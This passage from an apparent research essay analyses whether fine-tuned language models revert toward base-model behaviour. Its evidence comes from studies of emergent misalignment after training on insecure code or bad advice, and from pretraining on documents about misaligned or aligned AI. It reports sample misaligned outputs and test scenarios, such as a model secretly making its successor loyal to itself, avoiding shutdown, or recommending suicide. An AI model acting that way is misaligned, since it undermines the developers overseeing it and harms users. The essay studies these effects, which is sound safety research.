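The differences between base and starting model are −40, −20 and 0, and those between derivative and starting model are −20, 2 and 20. The products sum to 800 − 40 + 0 = 760. Dividing by 1,600 + 400 = 2,000 gives a return fraction of 0.38. The derivative's squared movement is 400 + 4 + 400 = 804, so the share is 760² / (804 × 2,000), or about 36%. A researcher who tested only refusals would have reported a 50% return and missed an equally large change in political opinion, on which the base and starting models do not differ.

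Both measures are needed because either can be high while the other is low. If a derivative covered the whole distance to its base model but also moved ten times as far in an unrelated direction, its return fraction would be 1 but its share only 1%. A derivative that moved straight toward its base model and stopped a hundredth of the way there would have a fraction of 0.01 and a share of 100%.

The choice of traits also matters, because traits that rise and fall together provide little more evidence than a single trait. The eight kinds of misbehaviour in the benchmark by Domingues and colleagues had a participation ratio of 1.63, meaning that they varied as if there were only 1.63 independent kinds. Costa and Vicente applied the same measure to characters. Movement toward the base model on all eight would therefore be weaker evidence of reversion than the number of traits suggests.

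Random error in the scores can also inflate the return fraction, because the starting model's scores appear in both differences. If a test overrates the starting model on some trait, both the base model and the derivative will seem lower on that trait by comparison. If all three models were identical and the test were equally noisy for each, the return fraction would come out at about 0.5. Testing the starting model twice, and using a different set of its scores in each difference, removes this bias.

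### The ceiling problem

Developers train assistants to score well on safety, so before any further fine-tuning an assistant is usually near the top of a safety scale and has little room to move except down. The base model has had no such training and usually scores lower. Almost any change in the assistant's score will therefore look like a return to the base model, whatever caused it.

The starting models that Domingues and colleagues tested, for example, had rates of at most 0.6% for hostility to human oversight and at most 5.4% for abusive content. These rates could rise a lot but could barely fall. The benchmark divides each change by the room left for an increase, which doesn't correct for the lack of room for a decrease.

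Random damage to a model's parameters can look like a return to pretrained behaviour. *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024) describes a method that shifts a model's parameters by increasing amounts in a random direction and scores its safety at each step. Bach and colleagues, who use the same method, describe the typical result as a "safety basin", in which the model stays safe within a certain distance of its original parameters, then abruptly becomes unsafe. A random shift teaches the model nothing and has no connection with pretraining, but a large enough shift lowers the model's safety score toward the base model's. A researcher who looked only at that score would record a return.

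One way around the problem is to use traits on which the starting model scores nearer the middle of the scale. Deception is one such trait, because its rate started at about half and the benign controls showed that it could fall as well as rise.

Another approach is to compare models question by question. Suppose a starting model scores 100 on each of two questions, its base model scores 60 and 100, and the derivative scores 100 and 80. The return fraction is zero, because the base model scores lower than the starting model only on the first question and the derivative only on the second. Comparing only the averages, 80 for the base model and 90 for the derivative, would make it look as if the derivative had gone halfway back.

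With many questions, some overlap will occur by chance. A researcher can estimate how much by repeatedly shuffling the derivative's changes among the questions and recalculating the return fraction. Because nearly all the changes are falls, the shuffled fractions will also be above zero. The actual return fraction is evidence that the derivative fails on the same questions as its base model only if it is clearly higher than the shuffled fractions.

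### The case for erosion

Giordani (2025) argues in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* that training on insecure code erodes the effects of post-training, so that the base model's behaviour returns, rather than creating new behaviour. Giordani compares three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B: the base model, the developer's assistant model, and a version that other researchers fine-tuned on insecure code.

The first test used a single harmful answer from the original work on emergent misalignment, in which a model asked for a wish says it would like to kill humans who are dangerous to it. Giordani ran this text through all three models and recorded the probability each assigned to it. The starting model's probability dropped as the answer became more unethical, while the base model and the derivative both assigned it similar, much higher probabilities. After the words "I wish I could", the starting model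 strongly favoured continuations such as "help", while the other two spread their probability over more words, including "control" and "erase".

Giordani repeated the measurement on 400 examples from each of nine datasets, some harmful and some harmless. The table shows results for five of the datasets. The first three columns of figures give the average log probability of an answer, where a figure closer to zero means a more probable answer. The last two give the return fractions calculated from average log probability and average entropy. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens.

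| Text | Starting model | Base model | Derivative | Return in log probability | Return in entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Insecure code | −105.4 | −49.7 | −18.3 | 157% | 29% |
| Answers to toxic requests | −235.3 | −171.2 | −164.7 | 110% | 32% |
| A second toxic set | −711.7 | −626.8 | −635.6 | 90% | 44% |
| Ordinary instructions (Alpaca) | −123.9 | −95.3 | −81.9 | 147% | 31% |
| True answers (TruthfulQA) | −77.5 | −43.1 | −33.9 | 127% | 25% |

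The pattern depends little on whether the text is harmful. The base model and the derivative both assigned higher probability to harmless text than the starting model did, and Giordani acknowledges that harmful and harmless datasets produced similar results. A likely reason is that post-training gives an assistant strong habits of phrasing, which make text written by anyone else improbable, and further training on someone else's answers weakens those habits.

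The derivative has not become like its base model either. If it had, both returns would be close to 100%. Instead, it gave more probability than the base model to eight of the nine datasets, while its entropy had gone only about a third of the way back to the base model's, so its predictions were still more confident. None of the nine datasets was a set of refusals. The two models would be most likely to differ on refusals, because models trained on insecure code still refuse most openly harmful requests.

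### Opposing gradients

Giordani also compared what the starting model would learn from the insecure-code data and from the control version, which has the same answers but does not cause broad misalignment, because the user asks for insecure code. For 400 examples of each, Giordani calculated the gradient for one late component of the network and measured the cosine similarity between every pair of gradients. Gradients were often similar within a version but often unrelated or opposed across versions. Giordani suggests that training on insecure code the user did not ask for actively reverses alignment.

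However, the opposition partly results from the calculation. Before comparing the gradients, Giordani subtracted the overall average from each. When the two groups are the same size, this makes their averages exact opposites, however similar they were originally. For example, the gradients (10, 1) and (10, −1) point in almost the same direction, with a cosine of 0.98. Their average is (10, 0), and subtracting it leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), with a cosine of −1.

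*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* compares the same two datasets in a way that avoids the problem, using a 14-billion-parameter Qwen assistant. It estimates how much the first step of training on each dataset would raise the model's preference for misaligned answers over aligned ones. Across 75 groups of test prompts, the effects of the two datasets had a correlation of 0.99. Both raised the preference for misaligned answers, and the difference between them was only about 7% of the effect they had in common. That difference was too consistent to be due to chance, so the user's stated purpose does affect what the model learns, but it doesn't reverse the effect.

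The same experiment gives the erosion view some unexpected support. A first step of training on harmless conversations also raised the preference for misaligned answers, slightly more than a step of the same size on insecure code did, whereas a random change to the parameters had almost no effect. Perhaps training on almost any text begins by weakening the effects of post-training. But this early weakening is unlikely to be the main reason three fine-tuned models became broadly misaligned, because their total parameter changes pointed in this direction much less than the first step on harmless conversations did.

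### Movement toward the base model and away from the line

The best evidence in Giordani's study comes from the models' activations. For each layer of the network, Giordani averaged the activations of the starting model and the base model over the first 64 tokens of the insecure-code answers, and took the difference as the direction that post-training had added:

v = average activation of starting model − average activation of base model

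Projecting a model's activations onto v gives one number per layer, which is high for the starting model and low for the base model. The derivative's number was close to the starting model's in the early layers and moved toward the base model's from about layer 30 onward.

Projection onto one direction does not measure movement perpendicular to it. In the three-trait example, the starting and base models had the same score for support for immigration, so the derivative's score on that trait does not affect the return fraction. Scores of 50, 70 and 0 would all give a fraction of 0.38, but reversion would explain 71%, 36% and 10% of the movement respectively. In Giordani's experiment, each layer has 5,120 numbers for each of 64 tokens, or about 328,000 in all, and the projection reduces them to one. The derivative may have moved much further in other directions than it did toward its base model.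 Reporting the squared cosine as well would have shown whether it did.

In Giordani's defence, a change unrelated to post-training should hardly have affected the projection, because with so many dimensions it would almost certainly be nearly at right angles to v, and activations have no ceiling that forces them to move one way. The drift also appeared when Giordani calculated v from other texts, both harmful and harmless, and it began at about the same layer each time. So training on insecure code very probably undid some of post-training's effects.

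It is unclear whether this erosion caused the misalignment. The direction v includes everything that separates an assistant from its base model, such as format and tone, and the drift was similar on harmful and harmless text. A derivative trained on secure code would have been a useful control, because such models don't become misaligned. If one had drifted just as far, the drift could not explain the misalignment.

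Giordani also proposes a reason why training on code affects conversation. The starting and base models' final-layer activations differ along a few main directions on insecure code, and along a few on answers to toxic requests. The second direction for code closely matched the first for toxic answers, which suggests that post-training suppresses both in the same way, so that weakening one weakens the other. When Giordani replaced the toxic answers with refusals, the match became negative, which Giordani counts as further evidence. But singular value decomposition, the method used to extract these directions, gives each one an arbitrary sign, so a negative match is equivalent to a positive one. A direction that appears for both refusals and toxic answers may reflect the subject of the request more than the harmfulness of the reply.

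Research on parameters suggests that much of the harm comes from movement off the line between the base and chat models. *AsFT* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) took the difference in parameters between Llama-2-7B's chat and base versions as the alignment direction, and fine-tuned the chat version on between 10 and 500 harmful examples. The resulting change in parameters was almost exactly at right angles to the alignment direction, with an average cosine of 0.0006. This means little by itself, because unrelated directions in so large a space are usually almost at right angles too.

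Yang and colleagues built a training method on this observation, and its results are more informative. The method penalises parameter changes off the alignment direction but not changes along it, even those that lead straight back to the base model. If harmful fine-tuning worked by moving the parameters back along that direction, the penalty would not prevent it. Yet in a test with 1,000 training examples, a tenth of them harmful, the penalty reduced the rate of harmful answers from 17.6% to 4.0% with no loss of accuracy on the task. Some of this reduction may have come from smaller updates overall, since the penalty restricts almost every direction. A model could also behave like its base model with quite different parameters, so only a comparison of behaviour can settle the question.

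### Comparing answers question by question

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) compared fine-tuned models with their base models. They fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 assistants with 32 billion parameters, one general and one for coding, on several narrow datasets, including insecure code, risky financial advice and bad medical advice. They gave the fine-tuned and base models the same questions, collected 50 or 100 answers to each, and had a judge model score every answer from 0 (totally harmful) to 100 (totally harmless).

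They tested whether each derivative's average scores differed systematically from the base model's. They also calculated the correlation between the two models' scores across questions, which is 1 if the scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. The table shows the percentage of derivatives with a statistically significant result at the 1% level.

| Questions | Derivatives | Average correlation | Significant correlation | Significantly different scores |
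| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 24 from the original work on emergent misalignment | 16 | 0.28 | 0% | 31% |
| 1,414 everyday questions | 5 | 0.30 | 60% | 60% |
| 320 questions about harm | 7 | 0.30 | 86% | 100% |

The low percentages in the first row are mostly due to the small number of questions. With only 24, a correlation has to be above about 0.5 to be significant at this level. The averages also hide large differences between derivatives. In the second row, which has 1,414 questions, even a correlation of 0.07 would be significant. The two derivatives without a significant result must therefore have had correlations close to zero, and the other three must have averaged about 0.5.

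A correlation of 0.3 means that two sets of scores share 9% of their variation (the square of 0.3). On the two larger sets of questions, a correlation of this size is usually too large to be due to chance. So on questions where the base model gives more harmful answers, the derivative is somewhat more likely to do so too.

This does not necessarily mean that the derivative has reverted to earlier behaviour. Some questions give any model more opportunity to cause harm. For example, a question about how to get revenge on a neighbour is more likely to receive a harmful answer than one about how to boil an egg. Two models with no common training could therefore show a correlation of 0.3. Comparing each derivative with a base model from a different family would be a suitable control, which Zhang and colleagues suggest but leave for future work.

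A correlation of 0.3 is also much lower than simple reversion would produce. Suppose the starting model scores 100 on every question and the derivative reverts a tenth of the way to its base model on each. The derivative's scores would then rise and fall exactly with the base model's, giving a correlation of 1. Random variation between answers can't explain much of the shortfall on the larger sets, because an average of 50 answers is accurate to within a few points and the derivatives' scores typically varied by about 25 points between questions. Either the derivatives reverted far on some questions and not at all on others, or something other than reversion mostly determined where they failed.

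### One derivative in detail

Zhang and colleagues list the individual scores for one derivative, the Qwen coding assistant after training on insecure code, which is the same kind of derivative that Giordani studied. The 24 questions are really eight questions in three formats: plain, with the answer required in JSON (a format for structured data), and with the answer required inside a Python template. These are the average scores for harmlessness:

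| Format | Starting model | Base model | Derivative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | 99.5 | 87.6 | 90.5 |
| JSON | 99.6 | 87.9 | 97.5 |
| Python template | 100.0 | 97.9 | 90.6 |
| All questions | 99.7 | 91.2 | 92.9 |

The derivative's overall average has moved 80% of the way back to its base model's. When the 24 questions are compared separately, though, the return fraction is only 0.31, and reversion explains 15% of the movement. Shuffling the derivative's changes among the questions would give a higher return fraction, averaging 0.38. The derivative therefore fails on the same questions as its base model no more often than expected by chance, and the correlation between their scores is −0.11.

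The two models did worst on different questions. The base model's lowest scores were 68, for responding to a user who had had enough of their husband, and 78, for a question about gender roles, both in the plain format. The derivative scored 94 and 99 on these. Its lowest score was 74, for suggesting ways to make a quick buck in the Python template, where the base model scored 96. The derivative's answers to that question also varied far more (a standard deviation of 37, compared with 9), so it probably gave a mixture of harmless and very harmful answers, which the base model did not.

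Uneven reversion can't explain this. Even if the derivative reverted more on some questions than on others, its scores should still fall between those of its starting model and its base model, but it scored below the base model on 11 of the 24 questions, including all eight in the Python template. The format is a better explanation. Betley and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code give more misaligned answers when the required format resembles their training data, as a Python template closely does. In this case, the fine-tuning data are a better predictor of where the derivative fails than the base model is.

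These figures come from one derivative and a small set of questions, and they depend on how the researchers prompted the base model. Base models don't follow instructions well, so the researchers rewrote each question in a "Question: ..., Answer:" layout. A different layout might have changed the base model's answers and therefore the return fraction. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a fairer comparison would use a base model trained to follow instructions but not to be safe.

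Another of their results fits erosion better. They made two datasets from chemistry questions on a public question-and-answer site, one with the highest-voted answers and one with the lowest-voted. Fine-tuning on either dataset caused broad misalignment, though the lowest-voted answers caused more. If bad content were the only cause, the highest-voted answers should have been harmless. Part of the effect may come from any training that replaces an assistant's usual way of answering.

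### Predicting failures before fine-tuning

Pretraining could still influence where a derivative fails, even if the derivative does not return to its base model's behaviour. To test this, Zhang and colleagues tried to predict derivatives' scores from activations recorded before fine-tuning. They ran each question, without an answer, through the base model and the starting model, and measured how strongly the question's activations pointed along 150 random directions. They then fitted a regression from these measurements to the derivative's later scores. On held-out questions, the base model's activations explained between 27% and 48% of the variation in scores, and the starting model's explained between 22% and 52%. When the researchers shuffled the scores among the questions, the regressions had no predictive power.

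So the models already represent something about a question that helps to predict how much damage fine-tuning will do to the answers. But the regression was fitted to the same derivative's scores on other questions, so it may only have picked out the kinds of question on which that derivative did badly. The starting model's activations also predicted the damage about as well as the base model's. If derivatives were recovering their base models' behaviour, one might expect the base model's activations to predict it better. Zhang and colleagues add that if the earlier model alone determined the outcome, training it on different datasets would produce nearly the same score on each question, which did not happen.

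The researchers also compared how activations shifted during fine-tuning. The more a test question's activations overlapped with those of the training questions before fine-tuning, the more similar their shifts were. At the last token of each question in one middle layer, this overlap explained 84% of the variation in how similar the shifts were, compared with 3% when the researchers used random directions instead. The analysis measured activations, not harm, but it suggests that how far a behaviour spreads to a new question depends on how similar that question looks to the training data.

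Under the strict form of reversion, misaligned fine-tuned models should behave like their base models. This conflicts with Betley and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning on insecure code misaligns a base model too. Models with different pretraining should also behave differently after fine-tuning, but in *Alignment Pretraining*, four models pretrained on different material about AI all gave comparably extreme answers after fine-tuning on harmful advice.

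## What unrelated or opposite training does to a trained model

Harmful fine-tuning is a poor test of whether models return to their pretrained behaviour, because the data would push a model toward harm anyway. Training that opposes a model's earlier training has the same weakness. Neutral data, which have no bearing on the trait being tested, avoid this problem. If a model trained on such data still moves steadily toward its base model's behaviour, something other than the content of the data must be causing the change.

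Varying the pretraining makes it easier to distinguish a pull toward pretraining from general damage to the network. Suppose two assistants go through the same post-training and then the same neutral training, but the first assistant's base model behaves worse than the finished assistant and the second's behaves better. A pull toward pretraining should make the first assistant worse and the second better. General damage might well make both worse, but there is no reason to expect it to improve either. This design therefore avoids the ceiling problem.

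Truly neutral data are hard to find. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) cites earlier work in which researchers selected harmless examples that resembled harmful ones in a model's internal representations or gradients, and found that training on them made the model less safe.

### Changing what pretraining contains about AI

*Alignment Pretraining* comes closest to this design. The researchers trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of higher-quality material. The models differed only in what their training text contained about AI. One model had ordinary text, and another had text with nearly all discussion of AI removed. The other two had ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, such as news articles and science fiction, about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems chose the misaligned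 action in one model's documents and the aligned action in the other's.

The test had 4,174 questions, each with a scenario and two actions to choose from. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the model's own. The misaligned action always brings some advantage, such as more resources or avoiding shutdown. The synthetic documents covered the scenarios behind 2,671 of the questions. On the other 1,503, the base model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 40% of the time, while the one trained with documents about aligned AI chose it only 6% of the time, so the documents did more than supply answers to memorise.

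All the models then received the same post-training, about 4 billion tokens of supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. The table gives the rate of misaligned choices on the 2,671 questions. It includes two more models that were given their synthetic documents only in a final billion tokens of pretraining. The middle column uses "You are an AI assistant." as the system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation), which is the closest to the one used for the base models. In the last column, the system prompt also describes the assistant as helpful, honest and harmless.

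| Text about AI in pretraining | Base model | Post-trained, plain prompt | Post-trained, "harmless" prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary web text | 44.7% | 41.0% | 33.5% |
| Mostly removed | 30.9% | 31.4% | 27.7% |
| Misaligned AI added throughout | 50.8% | 26.8% | 20.9% |
| Misaligned AI added at the end | 73.5% | 47.5% | 42.6% |
| Aligned AI added throughout | 9.2% | 12.4% | 9.3% |
| Aligned AI added at the end | 0.9% | 14.4% | 9.4% |

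Pretraining clearly affected the finished assistants. After identical post-training, and with the "harmless" prompt, the model pretrained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model whose pretraining included documents about aligned AI throughout. But the base models' ranking did not always carry over. The model that saw documents about misaligned AI throughout pretraining was worse than the ordinary-text model before post-training and better after it. The paper suggests that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target. On a personality questionnaire covering traits such as narcissism, post-training removed most of the differences between the models. The researchers trained only one model per condition, so some of the smaller gaps could be chance.

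This persistence is not yet evidence of a pull. To find out whether there is one, someone has to train the assistants further.

### A long benign run with no return

In *Alignment Pretraining*, the researchers further trained their post-trained models on 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python exercises, in about 1.9 million conversations. They kept the settings of the original supervised stage, so the training was not especially gentle. The models generally kept the misalignment rates they had at the end of post-training, regardless of how they were pretrained, and the paper reports no evidence of elasticity in this set-up. After an earlier run with about 120 million tokens, some models had seemed to return to the misalignment rates of their base models, but the researchers withdrew that finding when the longer run did not reproduce it.

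The test was more informative for some models than for others. With the plain prompt, the assistant trained on ordinary text was only four points from its base model, and the one trained with discussion of AI removed had almost the same rate as its base model, so a return would have changed either rate very little. The model trained on documents about misaligned AI throughout was 24 points below its base model. Returning even a quarter of that distance would have raised its rate by six points, and the measurement uncertainty was only about one point. Its rate stayed stable, which is good evidence against a strong pull toward the base model's behaviour.

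Reversion also predicts that further training should improve an assistant if its base model was better aligned. Post-training raised the rate from 9.2% to 12.4% for the model given documents about aligned AI throughout pretraining. (The paper attributes this rise to safety data that covered misuse and toxicity instead of deception or power-seeking.) Neutral training should therefore have lowered the rate again, but no such improvement appeared. However, a complete return would have been only about three points, so a partial one could have gone unnoticed. The model given these documents at the end of pretraining would be a much better test, because a complete return would take it from 14.4% to 0.9%. The paper states its conclusion for the pretraining mixes in general and does not discuss this model separately.

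A more serious objection is that the supposedly neutral run partly repeated post-training. Its multiple-choice questions came from the last stage of pretraining, but the researchers had already mixed such questions into post-training as conversations. Its Python exercises came from Olmo 3's post-training data, which also supplied most of the original post-training conversations. A defender of elasticity can therefore fairly say that the run barely disturbed what post-training had taught. Several hundred million tokens from other sources, such as customer emails or medical notes, would be a harder test.

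### Whether heavier post-training weakens the pull

Defenders of elasticity can also point to the amount of post-training. Under the theorem of Ji and colleagues, the fit to alignment data is more fragile than the fit to pretraining data by a factor of about k, the ratio of the pretraining dataset's size to the alignment dataset's. *Alignment Pretraining* used 550 billion tokens of pretraining and 4 billion of post-training, so its k is about 140. Ji and colleagues aligned their models on at most 10,000 examples. If those averaged 200 tokens, k was about 1.5 million for their TinyLlama copies with 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. Defenders can therefore argue that the theory predicts a far weaker pull toward pretrained behaviour in *Alignment Pretraining*, and that finding none does not count against it.

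The reply has some force, because we shouldn't expect light and heavy alignment training to last equally well. But it fits badly with the rest of the case for elasticity. A smaller k narrows the gap between the two kinds of fragility without making the alignment data safer. Ji and colleagues' own rebound experiments also count against the reply, since models with more alignment training lost their alignment faster.

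The reply would also greatly narrow the theory's scope. The token counts for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 give a k of about 130, so if the pull is negligible at 140, it should be negligible for Olmo 3 too. The theory might still apply to models with light post-training, such as Index SLM.

An experiment with smaller models, reported in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, offers some support for elasticity. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. They added safety material to the pretraining text from the start, after 20% of the tokens, after 60%, or not at all. The material included harmful passages rewritten to explain the danger, and harmful requests paired with refusals. Models without it were pretrained only on text that had passed a safety filter. All the models then had the same post-training,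 based on a dataset of about 200,000 conversations, and were finally trained for one pass on school mathematics problems.

The benefits of well-timed safety material were clearest after the mathematics training. The simpler of two explanations is that the models with this material had learned to refuse during both pretraining and post-training, and a behaviour that has been trained more should survive longer. The result would also be expected if post-training had hidden differences between the base models and the mathematics training had revealed them. The comparison would favour a pull towards pretrained behaviour only if some assistant had become safer during the mathematics training because its base model was safer still.

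The question matters in practice because elasticity has become a common argument for building safety into pretraining. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), for instance, cites the theorem to argue that alignment through post-training is shallow. But the case for building safety into pretraining doesn't depend on the theorem. If changes to the pretraining text have effects that last through post-training, a developer who wants a better-behaved assistant has a reason to make them, whether or not later training moves the assistant back toward its pretrained behaviour.

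### Harmful training with a well-behaved base model

The same family of models also provides a test of whether emergent misalignment is a form of reversion. The researchers fine-tuned the four main assistants on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports, updating only a small set of added parameters. Each dataset made all four assistants broadly misaligned, and none of the four kinds of pretraining consistently reduced the effect.

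The result for the model trained on documents about aligned AI is hard to reconcile with reversion. Its base model chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, and the finished assistant 12%. After harmful fine-tuning, every model's rate on the scenario questions rose well above that of the assistant it started from. A return to pretrained behaviour would have lowered this model's rate towards 9%.

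The persona selection view explains the result better. The synthetic documents described AI systems, but all the models had also been trained on the same web text about human swindlers, quacks and reckless friends, and training on bad advice could make the assistant resemble one of them. On that view, a better-behaved Assistant shouldn't offer much protection either. In the earlier numerical example, the malicious character was 30 times as likely as the careful one to write insecure code unasked. Even if pretraining made the malicious character ten times less probable initially, one extra training example would more than offset that, and these datasets contain thousands. The data-led view predicts the same outcome with fewer assumptions, so the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two.

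### Rebound without a base model

A model can lose a trained behaviour quickly without being drawn toward pretraining in particular. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, derive a formula for how supervised fine-tuning changes the probability S that a model gives an aligned answer. The simplest case has answers of one token and what they call an identity kernel, which means that training on an answer directly changes the score of that answer and no other. Let aᵢ be the share of answer i among the model's aligned answers, bᵢ its share among the non-aligned ones, pᵢ its frequency in the new data, and η the learning rate. For a small training step:

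ΔS ≈ η · S(1 − S) · [ Σ(aᵢ − bᵢ)pᵢ + (1 − S)Σbᵢ² − SΣaᵢ² ]

Huang and colleagues call the first sum in the brackets the driving force. It is positive when the new data resemble the model's aligned answers more than its non-aligned ones. The other two terms make up the rebound force, which depends only on the model's current answers. The sums of squares measure how little those answers vary. Σaᵢ² is 1 if the model always refuses in the same words and 0.1 if it uses ten refusals equally often.

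Suppose S is 0.9 and the model has ten equally common harmful answers. With a single stock refusal, the rebound force is 0.1 × 0.1 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.89. With ten equally common refusals, it is 0.01 − 0.09 = −0.08, about a tenth as strong. The formula is symmetrical, so there is a similar push toward alignment when a model nearly always gives the same harmful answer.

Nothing in the formula refers to the base model. If the new data favour neither kind of answer, the driving force is zero and S stops moving when the two rebound terms cancel, at

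S = Σbᵢ² / (Σaᵢ² + Σbᵢ²)

That is 9% in the example with one stock refusal and 50% in the example with ten, whether the base model gave aligned answers 5% or 95% of the time. These figures are only illustrative, because the shares aᵢ and bᵢ would change during training. Still, the rebound force pulls toward a balance between the model's current answers, and that balance would match the base model's rate only by coincidence.

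The word "force" may also overstate what the mathematics describes. A step of supervised fine-tuning raises the scores of answers in the data, which is the driving force, and lowers the scores of the model's current answers in proportion to their probability, which is the rebound force. If the new data exactly matched the model's own answers, the two would cancel and nothing would change. The rebound therefore appears when the new data leave out what the model already does, which is close to the ordinary meaning of forgetting. This may also explain why the benign run in *Alignment Pretraining* had so little effect, since much of its data resembled the earlier post-training data.

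Under the formula, a model does not always rebound faster the further it has moved from its pretrained state. When aligned and non-aligned answers are equally varied, the rebound is fastest at an S of about 79%. At 99% it is only a tenth as fast, because the factor S(1 − S) is so small. Longer alignment training can still speed up the rebound if it also makes the answers less varied.

Huang and colleagues extend the result to answers of many tokens, weighting each pair of texts by how much training on one affects the other. They assume these weights stay fairly stable, an assumption they defend for short fine-tuning runs but not for pretraining. They can't compute the two forces in a real language model, so their experiments check only whether models behave roughly as the theory predicts.

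### Two previous states in one

Huang and colleagues ran the experiments on base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B. They first trained each model briefly on a cleaned version of Alpaca so that it could follow instructions. They then trained the models toward a behaviour with 8,192 examples and away from it with another 8,192. In one version, they trained on safe answers to dangerous requests and then on unsafe answers. In another, they trained on bad advice and then on good advice.

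The models quickly returned to their baseline in both versions, however long the first stage had lasted. Misaligned models needed only a few steps of training on good advice. Ji and colleagues had found a similar symmetry with film reviews, and this result extends it to emergent misalignment. Misaligned behaviour seems to be about as fragile as aligned behaviour, at least when either has been added recently.

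But the baseline here was a base model with a light warm-up, which was both the state nearest to pretraining and the state just before the trained behaviour was added. The experiment therefore can't distinguish a return to pretraining from a return to the previous state. A test could separate these by starting with a finished assistant whose long post-training has taken it far from its base model, adding a new behaviour, and then training against that behaviour. An assistant that lost only its latest training would return to its state before the addition, while one that reverted toward pretraining would move past that state, toward the base model.

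Huang and colleagues tested the effect of narrow data by pairing the same harmful requests with four kinds of safe reply, from least to most varied: one fixed refusal, ten refusal templates, answers written by another model, and those answers rewritten in ten styles, such as poetic or technical. Models trained on more varied replies became safer in the first stage. In the second stage, models trained on narrower replies lost safety faster than others starting from the same level. Developers could use this result whatever its cause, since varied refusals are easy to produce.

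The second stage of this experiment used either unsafe answers or the cleaned Alpaca data, which are not specifically about safety. The models lost safety on Alpaca too, and again faster after narrower training. This seems to be only weak evidence of a pull, because Alpaca was also the warm-up dataset. Training on it again repeated the stage that had produced the baseline, which could by itself have moved the models back there. Alpaca's compliant replies also work against refusal, so the experiment does not fully supply the neutral test that the rebound experiments of Ji and colleagues lacked. An instruction dataset not used in the warm-up would at least have removed the repetition.

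### Traces that remain after a return

Even when a model's behaviour returns to its earlier level, its probabilities can still carry traces of the training that changed it. Huang and colleagues added a third stage that repeated the first, starting from the point in the second stage where the model's score matched the baseline. The match was to within half a percentage point for safety and sentiment and three points for misalignment. The longer the original training, the faster the models relearned the behaviour. This held for safe answers, misaligned answers, and positive and negative film reviews. A misaligned model that training on good advice seems to have corrected can therefore become misaligned again after a few steps of training on bad advice.

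At the same matched points, they measured the average log probability per token that Gemma-2-2B gave to the first-stage data, which is essentially the compression measure Ji and colleagues use to define elasticity. In one run with safe answers, it was −1.38 for the base model, −1.15 after 128 steps of safety training and then its reversal, and −1.04 after 1,024 steps and reversal. The other two runs gave nearly the same figures. By this measure, the models had not returned to where they began, although their safety scores had.

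Some of this difference may come from practice with material common to both training stages rather than from lasting alignment. Training a model on negative film reviews also makes it better at predicting positive ones, because both are film reviews, and the unsafe answers similarly shared their prompts with the safe ones. Longer training in the first stage may also have taken more steps to reverse, which would have given the model more practice with the shared material. Training a model only on the second-stage data would have shown how much of the difference this practice explains. The practice could also partly explain the faster relearning. Huang and colleagues consider the traces compatible with elasticity but not explained by it. The traces do mean that a matching score on one trait is weak evidence that a model has returned to its base model's distribution.

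### Bringing a misaligned model back

OpenAI's study of persona features includes a case in which the previous state and the pretrained state are far apart. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, then on secure code. After 35 steps on secure code, or about 120 examples, the model's misalignment score had fallen to 0.1%, which came from one ambiguous answer. Training on correct health advice instead, which is unrelated to code, worked almost as well, leaving a score of 0.5% after the same number of steps.

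As far as the test shows, the model returned to the behaviour of the finished assistant. The original GPT-4o had gone through OpenAI's full post-training and gave essentially no misaligned answers to questions of this kind. Wang and colleagues did not test GPT-4o's base model, so they can't rule out that it would have done well too. But the base version of the Qwen coding assistant did noticeably worse than the finished assistant on similar questions, and the retrained model's near-zero rate of misaligned answers looks more like that of a finished assistant than a base model. If the second round of fine-tuning had moved the model further toward its pretrained behaviour, it should have left some of the misbehaviour that post-training normally removes.

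On a wider set of tests, every kind of misbehaviour became rarer, but after 180 steps some kinds were still more common than in the original model. The model retrained on health advice also wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that retraining on the original subject reverses the earlier training more effectively, while retraining on another subject mainly stops the misbehaviour from spreading. Both the data-led and the persona selection views can explain this. Sound health advice is evidence of a careful adviser, but it contains little about how that adviser writes code.

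A small model that handles images as well as text recovered much less. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) fine-tuned Gemma3-4B on photographs of faces paired with racist answers. Its misalignment score on everyday questions about images rose from 1.4 to 70.7 on a scale from 0 to 100. They then trained it on about 2,000 harmless examples from an unrelated subject, and the score fell to 40.8, which is 43% of the way back to its original value. They scored only the worst of three answers to each question, which makes the remaining misalignment look larger, but they report the same trends for the average answer.

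This model was trained on more than ten times as many benign examples as GPT-4o but recovered less than half as much. The model's size, the strength of the harmful training and the use of images could all have contributed to the difference. A misaligned model doesn't immediately return to its previous state when training on harmful data ends.

Fine-tuning on benign data can also make an aligned model worse. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o became mildly misaligned and slightly incoherent after five to ten training steps on harmless datasets written by people. A version without safety training sometimes recommended suicide to users unprompted, and training it on harmless human-written data made this more common. Human writing is closer to pretraining text than GPT-4o's own polished answers are, so reversion is a natural explanation. But the loss of coherence suggests that the unfamiliar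 style could have disrupted the model in a way that had little to do with its base model. Running GPT-4o's base model on the same prompts would help to distinguish these explanations.

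## Which way values have moved in derivative models

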